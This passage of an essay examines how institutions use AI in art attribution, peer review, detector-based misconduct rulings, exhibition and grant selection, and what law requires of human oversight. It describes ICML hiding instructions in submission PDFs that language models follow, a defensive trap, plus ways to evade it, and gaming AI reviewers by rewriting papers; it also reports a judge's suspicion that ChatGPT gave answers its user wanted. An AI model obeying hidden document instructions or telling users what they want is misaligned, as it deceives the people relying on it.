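Popovici's best reply to her critics is that experts are often wrong. The German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi fooled dealers, auction houses and scholars for years. In 2006 Christie's announced the sale of one of his forged Max Ernsts, estimated at about £3 million. Popovici says experts approved every one of his paintings, and that her company's models have since classified as fake all the ones they tested.

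Beltracchi's success shows that specialists can agree and still be wrong, which weakens one of the National Gallery's arguments for *Samson and Delilah*, that no Rubens specialist has ever doubted it. But the same mistakes can also mislead a classifier, since specialists decide which works it is trained on. The company's test would be more persuasive if the models had not been trained on any Beltracchi forgeries and had accepted genuine works by the artists he imitated, since a model that rejected everything would also catch every fake.

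Technical analysis helped expose him. A painting dated 1914 contained titanium white, a pigment artists didn't yet use. Anyone who doubted this could have the paint tested again. A classifier's 91% is much harder to challenge, because Popovici says her company doesn't know for sure how its models reach their conclusions.

### When AI looks for documents

AI can also contribute evidence that others can check. UNIAN's *Нейромережа GPT-6.2 Astra за 22 хвилини розгадала історичну таємницю 200-річної давнини* describes an album of 34 Canadian landscapes from 1808 that Yale University bought in 2020. The historian Mark Humphries had been trying to identify the artist since 2022. He gave the pictures and his unsuccessful theories to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and after 22 minutes it named a French aristocrat, Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot.

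The model had found a reference to Chabot's travel diary in a footnote to a 2014 dissertation. Humphries was sceptical and ordered copies of the manuscript. He recognised the handwriting from the album and found that the route matched. In the entry for 18 June 1808, Chabot wrote that he had made a sketch at Fort St Joseph, and described the view shown in the album.

The model did the part that a specialist had been unable to do, so AI is useful for more than routine searches. Humphries didn't have to trust the model, because he could read the diary himself, as can anyone who disagrees with him. A museum could accept this attribution without knowing anything about how the model works.

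### The Center for Art Law framework

Popovici, Tarsis and colleagues try to set standards for the field in *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in Art Authentication*. Art Recognition, a company that sells AI analyses, developed the framework and co-wrote it with the Center for Art Law, a non-profit organisation in Brooklyn. The document discloses that the company helped to write the rules for using the kind of analysis it sells.

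Most of the rules are sensible, and some would be inconvenient for the company. Developers should disclose how many positive and negative examples they used, which experts helped choose them and where the gaps are. They should also get outsiders to validate their models, and say when a painting falls outside what a model can handle. Users should not present a score, however high, as definitive evidence, and should seek support from connoisseurship, provenance and scientific tests.

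The glossary is less careful, defining a confidence score as "a calibrated prediction" that aims to reflect the real likelihood that a work is authentic. Navigating.art disputes this, and calibration is especially hard to show for contested paintings because nobody knows whether they are authentic. A buyer who read only the glossary might well take a score of 91% to mean a 91% chance that the work is authentic.

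The framework also leaves open who should answer for the result. It says that conclusions should emerge through "dialogue" between machine outputs and human reasoning, and suggests that a compliance officer might oversee the use of AI. But a compliance officer can't explain why a picture is by Rubens. A museum that follows the framework would still need to name the curator who reached that conclusion.

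### The NeurIPS position papers

With a recent text, the supposed author is usually alive and can answer questions. But an institution that doubts the answers may have little evidence except the text itself.

In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected 178 position papers (papers that argue for a view) because it believed AI had written too much of them. Authors could use AI in their research, but they had to write the paper substantially themselves, with AI limited to copy-editing and similar changes, and declare how they had used it.

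NeurIPS (2026) gives the chairs' reasons. AI-generated text can read smoothly but depart from what the authors meant, and reviewers have to do the checking the authors should have done. If the text is good, it is unclear who deserves the credit. The chairs accept that somebody could use AI responsibly and verify every line, but readers cannot tell whether they did.

To enforce the rule, the chairs used a commercial detector called Pangram. It divides a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags any passage with an estimate above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of passages flagged, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that AI wrote 90% of the words or that there is a 90% chance the authors broke the rule. Of 969 papers, 273 scored 100%.

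The chairs found this surprisingly high and ran several tests:

- They tried Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT existed. None scored even 50%.
- They shortened the passages to about 100 words, so that a few AI-written sentences could not condemn a long passage. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.
- They ran the shorter passages on ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT. All ten scored at least 70%, but only seven reached 90%. The chairs accepted that they would miss more AI-written papers in return for fewer false accusations.
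- They took passages from ten of the 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5 alter them in twelve ways, from correcting spelling to writing a passage from a one-sentence plan. Pangram flagged none of the permissible uses and did flag the clearly forbidden ones.

The 2022 papers are good evidence that Pangram rarely mistakes purely human writing for AI. The evidence about permitted AI editing is weaker. If Pangram wrongly flagged a quarter of passages that AI had only polished, a test of ten such passages would still produce no false alarms about 6% of the time. One wrongly flagged passage wouldn't be enough to reject a paper, but an author who polished every paragraph the same way might have wrongly flagged passages throughout.

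The chairs then applied these thresholds:

| Score | Further condition | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Rejected |
| At least 80% | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this threshold, or had another paper rejected | 79 | Rejected |
| At least 50% | The author denied using AI or didn't declare it | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for evidence |

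Authors normally could not appeal the 178 rejections. For the other 123 papers, they had until 15 June to provide a version history. They had to identify a version from before they used AI and one from just after AI's largest edits, then show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result.

### Who decided that a paper broke the rule?

People judged that position papers should be human-written, given what the track is for, and they chose the detector and the thresholds. But for 77 papers, the detector's score alone determined whether the authors had broken the rule. The chairs' account doesn't mention anyone reading those papers before rejecting them.

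The chairs delegated to Pangram the finding that a particular author broke the rule, even if they had good evidence that the detector would usually be right. They had set the threshold in advance, as examiners do with fixed marking rules, but they couldn't tell from "at least 90%" which papers would fail until Pangram had scored them.

The additional conditions added little judgement about the papers. A second rejected paper is evidence about an author's habits, but if Pangram misclassified someone's style once, it could easily do so again. The lowest threshold, 50%, applied to authors who denied using AI, while those who admitted it were penalized only at 80%. That makes sense if the denial was false, but if the detector was wrong, an honest author was worse off for telling the truth and couldn't appeal.

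The chairs wanted people to have thought of and verified the ideas, but the detector, Pangram, can only assess the wording. The chairs say that responsible and irresponsible users of AI are often indistinguishable, and that the research community should not bear the burden of telling them apart. This is a reasonable argument for a strict rule about wording that authors knew about before they submitted, but a weaker argument for refusing appeals. Reading up to 178 more version histories would have been a lot of work for the organisers, but a person would then have considered each author's evidence.

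### Students accused by a detector

A student accused of cheating may be unable to graduate, whereas a rejected author can submit the paper elsewhere. In October 2025 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating, though it said the figures overstated the problem.

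Some students said the main evidence against them was a report from Turnitin's AI detector. The university asked students for notes and internet search histories to show that the work was theirs. It took six months to clear one nursing student, whose transcript showed "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

Like the NeurIPS authors, these students had to prove how they had written something, but nobody had told them in advance to keep the evidence, and they had much more to lose. A university could use a detector to choose which students to ask about their essays, since a student who wrote an essay can usually discuss it. The person who decides that a student committed misconduct should have had that conversation and be able to explain the conclusion without mentioning the detector's score.

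### Why AI can't be an author

Journals also have to decide whose name goes on a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many medical journals follow, requires an author to contribute substantially to the work, help draft or revise it, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. A current AI model could plausibly meet the first two conditions.

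Since 2023 the ICMJE has said that chatbots should not be authors because they can't be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, took the same position that year, adding that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright because it is not a legal entity. Both bodies allow authors to use AI if they disclose it, and hold those authors responsible for whatever it contributes. This is more permissive than the NeurIPS rule, which limited how much of the text AI could write.

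A museum label credits the painter without making them answerable for the work. A paper's byline gives credit too, but it also identifies whom readers can ask if the figures look wrong. A model could write a flawless paper and still not qualify as an author, because it can't answer for it. If AI had the main idea, a byline with only human names gives people credit they didn't earn. A clear statement of what the AI did can correct that without listing the model as an author.

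Human authors don't always meet the standard either. On a paper with hundreds of authors, hardly anyone could defend every result. To address this, the ICMJE says each author should know which colleagues are responsible for which parts, so that a reader with a question can still find the right person.

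## Selecting papers, artworks, books and grants

Selection involves both checking work for errors, such as an invalid proof or a budget that doesn't add up, and preferring some kinds of work to others. Knowing whether Rubens painted a picture, for example, doesn't settle whether a museum should hang it. This section starts with research papers because machine-learning conferences have written unusually explicit rules about what AI may do, and at least one has enforced them on a large scale.

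### Who judges a conference paper

A large conference sends each paper to several reviewers, who write reports. An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, compares the reports, weighs the authors' replies and recommends a decision. The programme chairs are responsible for the final list. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, Mao describes handling 16 papers, more than at any earlier conference, and having to find the time at weekends.

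An area chair with that workload probably spends more time judging the reports than the papers. If a reviewer submits a language model's report as their own, the area chair will think an expert has read the paper when perhaps nobody has.

### ICML's two policies

For 2026, ICML wrote two policies for reviewers. Policy A bans language models, apart from inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B allows reviewers to give the paper to a model, provided the service doesn't train on it and limits how long it keeps the data, but restricts what they may ask:

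| A reviewer may ask a model to | A reviewer may not ask a model to |
|---|---|
| Explain background concepts | Summarise the paper |
| Answer clarifying questions about the paper | Assess its quality or significance |
| Find related work and identify overlaps | Identify its strengths and weaknesses |
| Polish a review that the reviewer has written | Suggest key points, an outline or questions for the authors |
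| | Write the review |

Under both policies, reviewers must read the whole body of the paper and answer for everything in their review. In ICML's sample workflow, reviewers write their summary, criticisms and overall judgement outside the chatbot, and return to it only to polish the text. This roughly matches the distinction between decision support and delegation, because the reviewer forms a view before the model edits the review.

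Letting reviewers use a model to look for overlaps is the most doubtful permission on the list. A reviewer who asks a model which earlier work resembles the paper may get back most of an argument that the paper isn't new. The reviewer can check each overlap the model lists, but may never think of the comparisons it left out.

The organisers explain their choices in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed two random samples of past reviewers. The first survey offered 1,100 people a choice between limited and broader use of AI. Several of the 150 who replied asked why there was no complete ban, so the organisers offered one in a second survey of 500 others, which drew 74 replies. As reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred the ban and 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. As authors, about half wanted reviewers who used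 no AI.

With 74 replies, the figure for authors could easily be off by ten percentage points, and people who care about AI were probably more likely to answer. But the survey is good enough to show that either policy alone would have upset many people. About 70% of respondents said they were likely to use a model to polish their reviews, and about 40% said losing help with writing would hamper them. ICML allowed polishing and the next two most popular uses, explaining background and finding related work. It barred summaries, which came fourth, because it wanted people to do the assessing.

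Authors could insist on Policy A, the ban, but if they also reviewed, they had to be willing to follow it. ICML told each reviewer which policy applied to all the papers they were reviewing, and assigned Policy A only to people who had said they would accept it.

### The 497 rejected papers

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, in which 506 reviewers had used AI despite being barred from doing so. ICML then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. The papers belonged to 398 of the 506 reviewers, who were reviewing because ICML requires each submission to nominate an author as a reviewer.

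To catch them, the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission to include two particular phrases in the review. A language model would read the instruction, but a person wouldn't see it. The organisers drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

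A person then inspected every flagged review to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden text. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000. This is much better evidence than the style detector NeurIPS used on its position papers. If an accused reviewer asks for an explanation, an organiser can point to two odd phrases in the review and the hidden instruction in the PDF to include them, without relying on a detector's score.

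The method misses many violations, though, because it mostly catches people who upload the PDF and paste the answer into the form. The hidden instructions became known early in the review period, and anyone who knew about them could remove them or edit the phrases out. A reviewer who gave a model only their own draft to polish would also have gone undetected, because the model would never have seen the PDF.

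The penalty was harsh on co-authors, who lost a paper because of a review they hadn't written. ICML had warned that reviewers who broke the rules might lose their own submissions, and a lighter penalty might not have deterred anybody. But the organisers say they weren't judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. They certainly weren't judging the quality of the 497 papers, some of which already had a full set of reviews.

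*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* calls ICML's two-policy system impossible to enforce. That is too strong for the ban, which ICML did enforce against careless reviewers, but it is nearly true of Policy B. Polishing a review with a model leaves much the same traces as having the model write it, and a PDF can't show whether a reviewer asked for an explanation or a list of weaknesses. The organisers admit that they rely partly on honesty, as conferences always have for confidentiality.

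In 2026, ICLR, another machine-learning conference, instead required people to disclose any language-model use. A detector classed about 21% of its 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. That share can't be compared directly with ICML's 1%, because ICML's method was designed to avoid false accusations and missed anyone who took a little care to avoid detection.

### An AI review beside the human ones

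At its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own draft. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

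The AI gave no scores and didn't recommend accepting or rejecting anything. Authors and committee members then rated AI and human reviews on nine criteria, using a scale from −2 to 2. AI came out ahead on six of the nine. The table shows its five largest leads and the three criteria on which it did worse:

| Criterion | Difference between AI and human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI better by 0.67 |
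| Raising points nobody had considered | AI better by 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | AI better by 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | AI better by 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasising minor issues | AI worse by 0.38 |
| Containing technical errors | AI worse by 0.22 |
| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | AI worse by 0.11 |

Respondents said the AI misread some equations and tables and wrote too much. In their written comments, they complained most often that it judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. A separate test with 783 planted errors gives this complaint some support. The finished reviews caught 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the significance errors. The stage that dealt with significance had caught 53%, but the system dropped some of those findings when it compiled its report.

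The survey drew 5,834 responses, but people chose whether to answer, and only 12 of the responses about AI reviews came from area chairs. It is therefore good evidence of what authors and reviewers thought, but provides very little evidence about area chairs, who are closest to the decisions.

The AI reviews influenced decisions even though they gave no score. Of the committee members who answered, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and others may have been influenced without noticing. This matters most for papers rejected in the first phase, because senior committee members could already read the AI reviews, but authors could reply to them only if their paper reached the second phase. If the AI misread an equation and a committee member believed it, the author could learn of the mistake only after the rejection.

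### What "81.8% accurate" means

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could itself decide to accept or reject a paper. It gave an open-weight model several reviewing personalities, such as a theorist who cares about formal arguments and an empiricist who cares about experiments. Another AI agent combined their reports into a verdict. On 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, the verdicts were 81.8% accurate, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer.

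"Accurate" here means that the verdict matched ICLR's own decision. The human reviewers' reports helped to produce that decision, which gave them an advantage the AI didn't have, so the comparison probably understates how well the AI did.

The choice of papers makes the task look easier than it is. The researchers included every paper that ICLR had picked for a talk or a spotlight, so these made up 593 of the 893 accepted papers in the sample (66%), compared with 16% of accepted papers at the conference. The sample therefore had relatively few papers that only just got in. The researchers also counted 500 papers withdrawn by their authors as rejected, so for a quarter of the sample the "right answer" wasn't a decision by ICLR.

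Even with a perfect sample, past decisions would be an unreliable standard. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, experiments at NeurIPS found that about half of accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers. Suppose a conference accepts 25% of submissions, and a second, equally good committee also accepts 25%, but only half of its choices are the same. Each committee would accept 12.5% of submissions that the other rejected, so the second would be only 75% accurate when measured against the first. A system that scored 100% would have learned to reproduce even those of the first committee's decisions that were due to chance.

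A fairer comparison uses reviews that people submitted to ICLR 2026, where area chairs saw both human reviews and ones that a detector had classed as AI-generated. Average human scores ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for scores from AI-generated reviews. But area chairs may have discounted reviews that sounded like a chatbot, which would lower the AI figure even if the scores were sensible.

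ReviewerToo's agents also became more lenient after reading the authors' replies, and accepted more papers that ICLR had rejected. Sahu and colleagues suspect the model deferred too readily to people. They recommend leaving final judgements to humans, especially on borderline papers. Newer models would probably match past decisions more closely, but that would not show that the decisions were right.

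### The NeurIPS experiment

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS designed a better test of AI as an assistant to reviewers. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, to use a language model as they like, or to use one with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which group each came from. Reviewers and authors must agree to take part, and the system records every prompt and response.

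NeurIPS does not seem to have published any results yet. Random assignment should show whether AI help changes the reviews and whether area chairs prefer them. The records could also show whether reviewers ask the AI for explanations or verdicts, which ICML can't observe. But a review can please an area chair without leading to a better decision, and reviewers who know their questions are being recorded may behave better than usual.

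### Should AI read the paper first?

Submissions to *Management Science* rose from 4,710 in 2024 to 5,735 in 2025. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026), published in that journal, proposes making AI the first reviewer of every paper. A system tailored to the journal would immediately write a critique, and the authors could answer it or withdraw the paper. Human reviewers would then receive the paper, the critique and the answer. The AI would make no recommendation, and people would still judge contribution, novelty and impact.

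They argue that reviewers already use AI secretly, with unknown prompts and unknown effects, whereas a journal could measure the effect of a tool that it ran itself. They also offer a mathematical model. Each reviewer's report is a noisy estimate of the paper's quality. A reviewer who sees the AI's critique gives it a weight *w* and their own opinion a weight 1 − *w*. If the editor averages the reports of *m* reviewers, the error variance is

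*w*² × (AI variance) + (1 − *w*)² × (variance of one reviewer) / *m*

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but not the first, because everyone has read the same critique and shares its mistakes.

In one of their examples, three unaided reviewers produce an error variance of 0.476. The journal then drops one reviewer, gives the other two 50% more time each, and has them put a weight of 0.2 on an AI that is noisier than any of them. The variance falls to 0.463, so adding a weak AI reviewer makes the decision slightly more reliable with the same total human effort.

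The result depends heavily on how much weight the reviewers give the AI. With the same figures, the new arrangement beats the old one only if that weight is between about 0.15 and 0.31. At 0.5, the variance rises to 0.65, much worse than with no AI. Dropping the third reviewer doesn't help either. If the journal kept all three for their original hours and added the AI at a weight of 0.2, the variance would be 0.385. The example therefore supports adding an AI review more than it supports replacing a human one, although a journal that can't find a third reviewer may have no choice.

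The model also assumes that the AI's errors are as likely to raise a paper's score as to lower it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* gives reasons to doubt this. The researchers had AI agents review 60 ICLR papers, then had a language model rewrite the papers without doing any new research. Rewriting cost about 25 cents a paper and raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. The AI reviews also resembled one another more than human reviews did. One AI model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of more than a fifth of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of the papers.

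The paper sets two minimum conditions for automating reviews: AI must preserve the variety of expert opinion and must not be easy to game. Human reviewers have biases too, but their biases differ from one another and so partly cancel out, and an author who learns to please one reviewer hasn't learned to please them all. Bhargava and colleagues reply that gaming can't guarantee acceptance as long as people make the decisions, and that a journal can vary its prompts. They also see no harm in authors making a paper clearer to satisfy the AI.

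Neither side wants AI to accept or reject papers. They disagree about whether reviewers should read an AI review before they have formed an opinion, and on this point the proposal looks weaker than ICML's Policy B. Bhargava and colleagues mention in a note that a journal could withhold the AI review from one reviewer. The journal could also withhold it from all reviewers until they had written down their main points. That would save less time, but the AI could still catch errors the reviewers had missed, and the editor would still get independent opinions.

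### An exhibition selected by ChatGPT

In 2023 the Nasher Museum of Art at Duke University had a gap in its schedule, and its chief curator joked that ChatGPT should fill it. When the curators first asked ChatGPT to propose an exhibition from their collection, it suggested van Gogh's *Starry Night*, which belongs to a museum in New York. A Duke professor and his students then built a version that could use the museum's records of about 14,000 objects.

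The resulting show had 21 works, according to the team's abstract, *Curated by Artificial Intelligence*. Miao explains in *Curatorial Chatbot* that the curators wanted to give ChatGPT as much freedom as possible, so they asked it for themes as well as works. It repeatedly suggested dreams, the subconscious, utopia and dystopia. It also made up titles to fit these themes, such as "Utopia", "Dystopia" and "Consciousness" for three ancient stone figures from Mexico, and it chose a damaged bowl that the curators wouldn't normally have displayed.

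The curators printed their own comments below ChatGPT's labels. They called the reason for selecting the Mexican pieces "unclear" and guessed that the figures' likely use in burials had suggested the unconscious. A curator who picked the bowl could have explained why she chose it, even if nobody else agreed.

The Nasher Museum of Art did no harm by having ChatGPT organize an exhibition, because it told visitors what they were looking at. Its *Act as if you are a curator* page says the exhibition "is organized by ChatGPT" and names the people who supported it. ChatGPT invented titles, but current models can look at pictures and would be much less likely to do that. A current model could also give a fluent reason for choosing an object, but the museum would still have to decide whether to endorse that reason.

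### Library books and research proposals

In the same year, a school district in Mason City, Iowa, used ChatGPT to help decide which books to remove from its schools. A new state law required schools to remove books that described or depicted a sex act. Staff thought they couldn't read every book in time, so they drew up a list of books that people often challenged and asked ChatGPT whether each one contained such a description. The district removed 19 titles, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved*.

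The state's legislators had chosen the criterion, and whether a book meets it is mostly a matter of fact. Anyone can open *Beloved* and look for the passage. Applying the criterion was therefore a better task for AI than choosing an exhibition, but the district didn't give ChatGPT the books, so it answered from whatever it had learned in training. A librarian could have asked for the page number and checked it. Staff also decided which books to ask about, so a book that nobody had complained about could stay on the shelf whatever it contained.

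Research funders face a similar screening problem to the story prize. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has piloted a system that flags immature biomedical proposals and suggests removing them before peer review. A person who reads a flagged proposal can disagree with the suggestion and explain why. But if a system learns from earlier decisions, its criterion is the taste of past panels, including any reluctance to fund unfamiliar ideas. As with ReviewerToo, it could look very accurate while repeating the panels' mistakes.

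### The cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, normally awards grants after experts, its own staff and an advisory council have considered each application. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of these grants within a few days. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) established how the government had chosen them.

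After the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated their grants for any connection with DEI. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, then took over. Neither had any experience of awarding grants or judging humanities projects. Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants that NEH staff had marked as unconnected with DEI and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer yes or no, with a reason of under 120 characters. According to Fortune (2026), the prompt also told it to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description", perhaps so that the answers could go straight into a spreadsheet.

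Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT would interpret the term. Neither man read the applications. The projects ChatGPT classified as DEI included a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and a project to recover ancient Jewish texts. It also classified digitising African American newspapers from California as DEI, because this would preserve "underrepresented voices".

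The judge, Colleen McMahon, suspected that ChatGPT had inferred which answers Fox wanted and given them. That may be true, but the question alone explains many of the answers, because almost any project about people relates to diversity "at all". A better model would probably have answered no for the book about plastics, but it might well have answered yes for the newspapers, and that would have been defensible given the question. For the newspapers grant, the criterion was a bigger problem than the model, because Congress had specifically told the NEH to support work on minority cultures.

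ChatGPT may also have had little influence on the decisions. The NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, testified that the aim was "a clean slate", and DOGE spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years. When McDonald wrote that projects should continue if the spreadsheet itself showed no DEI component, Fox and Cavanaugh refused. So even a "no" from ChatGPT may not have saved a grant. In many cases the two men seem to have already wanted to cancel the grant, and ChatGPT gave them a reason to record.

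McDonald didn't know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He later said that some of its reasons made no sense, and he had told DOGE in an email that "it's your decision". But DOGE staff had typed his name on the cancellation letters. The letter quoted in the ruling left out ChatGPT's reason for the particular grant and gave only general grounds, including the agency's new priorities, an executive order and an unspecified failure to comply with the grant's terms. A historian who wanted to know why she had lost her funding would have had to ask McDonald, who hadn't made the decision and disagreed with parts of it.

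More details emerged only through a lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed how anyone had chosen which grants to cancel, and produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered it to. International Business Times UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reports that the government argued that ChatGPT, not officials, had decided which grants to cut. Judge McMahon rejected this argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". On 7 May 2026 she ruled the cancellations unlawful and permanently barred the government from carrying them out. The NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

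The four cases differ in who could answer for a single choice:

| Case | Who chose the criterion? | Who applied it? | Who could explain one result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasher exhibition | ChatGPT proposed themes and the curators accepted them | ChatGPT | Nobody, though the curators could guess |
| Mason City library | State legislators | ChatGPT, to a list that staff drew up | Anyone who found the passage in the book |
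| "la Caixa" proposals | The foundation, partly through its past decisions | AI first, then people | A person who had read the proposal |
| NEH grants | The administration and DOGE staff | DOGE staff, with ChatGPT for some grants | Fox and Cavanaugh at best, but not the man whose name was on the letter |

### When taste is the product

Suppose a small press publishes whatever its editor thinks is good. Its owner could test whether an AI picks the books the editor would have picked, the ones that sell, or the ones that win prizes. None of these tests would show that the AI was right. If next year the editor accepts a kind of novel she would have turned down this year, she has changed her mind, but an AI trained on her old choices would count the change as an error.

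Readers buy the press's books because they have come to trust a particular editor's taste, and that is a reason for the owner to keep her. Accuracy isn't, because nobody can show that she is right either. Readers can argue with her, and she can tell a disappointed author what she didn't like. As with a degree, the press could let an AI choose instead if it said so openly, and some readers might like the results.

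It would be more worrying if fifty presses did the same. Editors may have narrow tastes, but their tastes differ, so a novelist rejected by one can try another. If most presses used the same model, a writer whose work it rated poorly might find no publisher. The Nasher's ChatGPT kept returning to the same few themes, and AI reviews of ICLR papers kept repeating the same questions. A press that tested the model only on its own submissions would miss the problem, because seeing it requires comparing what all the presses publish.

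A public funder has much less freedom to follow its taste, because it spends taxpayers' money for purposes that a legislature has set, and a historian who is turned down for an NEH grant can't apply to a rival national endowment. The funder still has to choose between good projects, and no test will show which choice is correct. It can at most offer an unsuccessful applicant a person who has read the proposal and can explain why the panel preferred another one.

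Academic journals judge both whether a result is correct and whether it is interesting enough to publish. They can test whether AI checks proofs better than reviewers do by planting errors in the proofs. Whether a correct result is interesting enough depends on what the journal wants its field to pay attention to, and an editor who leaves that judgment to a model trained on past issues will tend to get more of what the journal has already published.

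## What the law reserves to a person

Few laws require a person to make a particular judgement. Most rules on automated decisions give rights to the people affected or make institutions set up some kind of supervision. A university could obey several of them without anybody judging a student's essay.

### The right not to face a fully automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for someone or affect them about as seriously. An institution may take such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

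The word "solely" seems to offer an easy way to avoid the rule by having one organisation's computer produce a score and another organisation's staff act on it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but called the details a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

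The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score was itself a decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA wouldn't have decided anything and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

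An exam board that paid an outside company to produce marks and confirmed nearly all of them would be in much the same position as the bank. The ruling is less help when a university runs the model itself, because the court was worried about a gap between two organisations. A score that settles almost every case is a decision, but the ruling sets no threshold, and the court didn't have to consider a ranking that a panel follows seven times out of ten.

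### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept Article 22 after Brexit but has now replaced it. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the new rules into force on 5 February 2026. Under the amended *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so the rules still apply when a person approves a decision without really considering it.

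But the rules themselves are weaker. A British institution may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them give their views, have a person intervene and contest the result. Automation is still banned, with exceptions, mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. A university that used AI to decide whether an illness excused a missed exam would therefore face a stricter rule than one that used AI to mark the exam.

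Under the ICO's draft guidance, updated in March 2026, for human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the data behind the result. This applies to every decision about a person, so spot checks aren't enough. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement. Williamson left open the case of specialists who only watch the statistics of machine-marked questions, but on this test they aren't meaningfully involved.

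If a British lecturer did what AlGhamdi did with his 25 papers, reading Claude's reports and approving the marks without going back to most of the scripts, the marks would probably count as solely automated decisions. He would have the authority and the expertise, but he would hardly have considered the students' answers, which are the data behind the marks. The ICO lists awarding grades among its examples of significant decisions. If these marks were significant enough to qualify, the university would owe its students the four safeguards. AlGhamdi's students already had most of these.

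So the British rules would probably allow this way of marking. In the EU, the university would need one of the exceptions. AlGhamdi had his students' consent, but consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and a student may not feel free to refuse the person who marks her work.

Institutions may not realise that these rules apply to them. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports the regulator's finding that many employers called their recruitment tools decision support, although the evidence suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved.

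The test could also change. Ministers can make regulations, which Parliament must approve, declaring whether a particular arrangement, such as a two-second approval, counts as meaningful involvement. Regulations that took effect in May 2026 also require the regulator to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, as Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

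### The AI Act's duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant for certain uses, and puts duties on the companies that supply them and the organisations that use them. Annex III lists these uses, four of which concern education: deciding who is admitted, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating during tests (Limante, 2026, in *AI in Education*).

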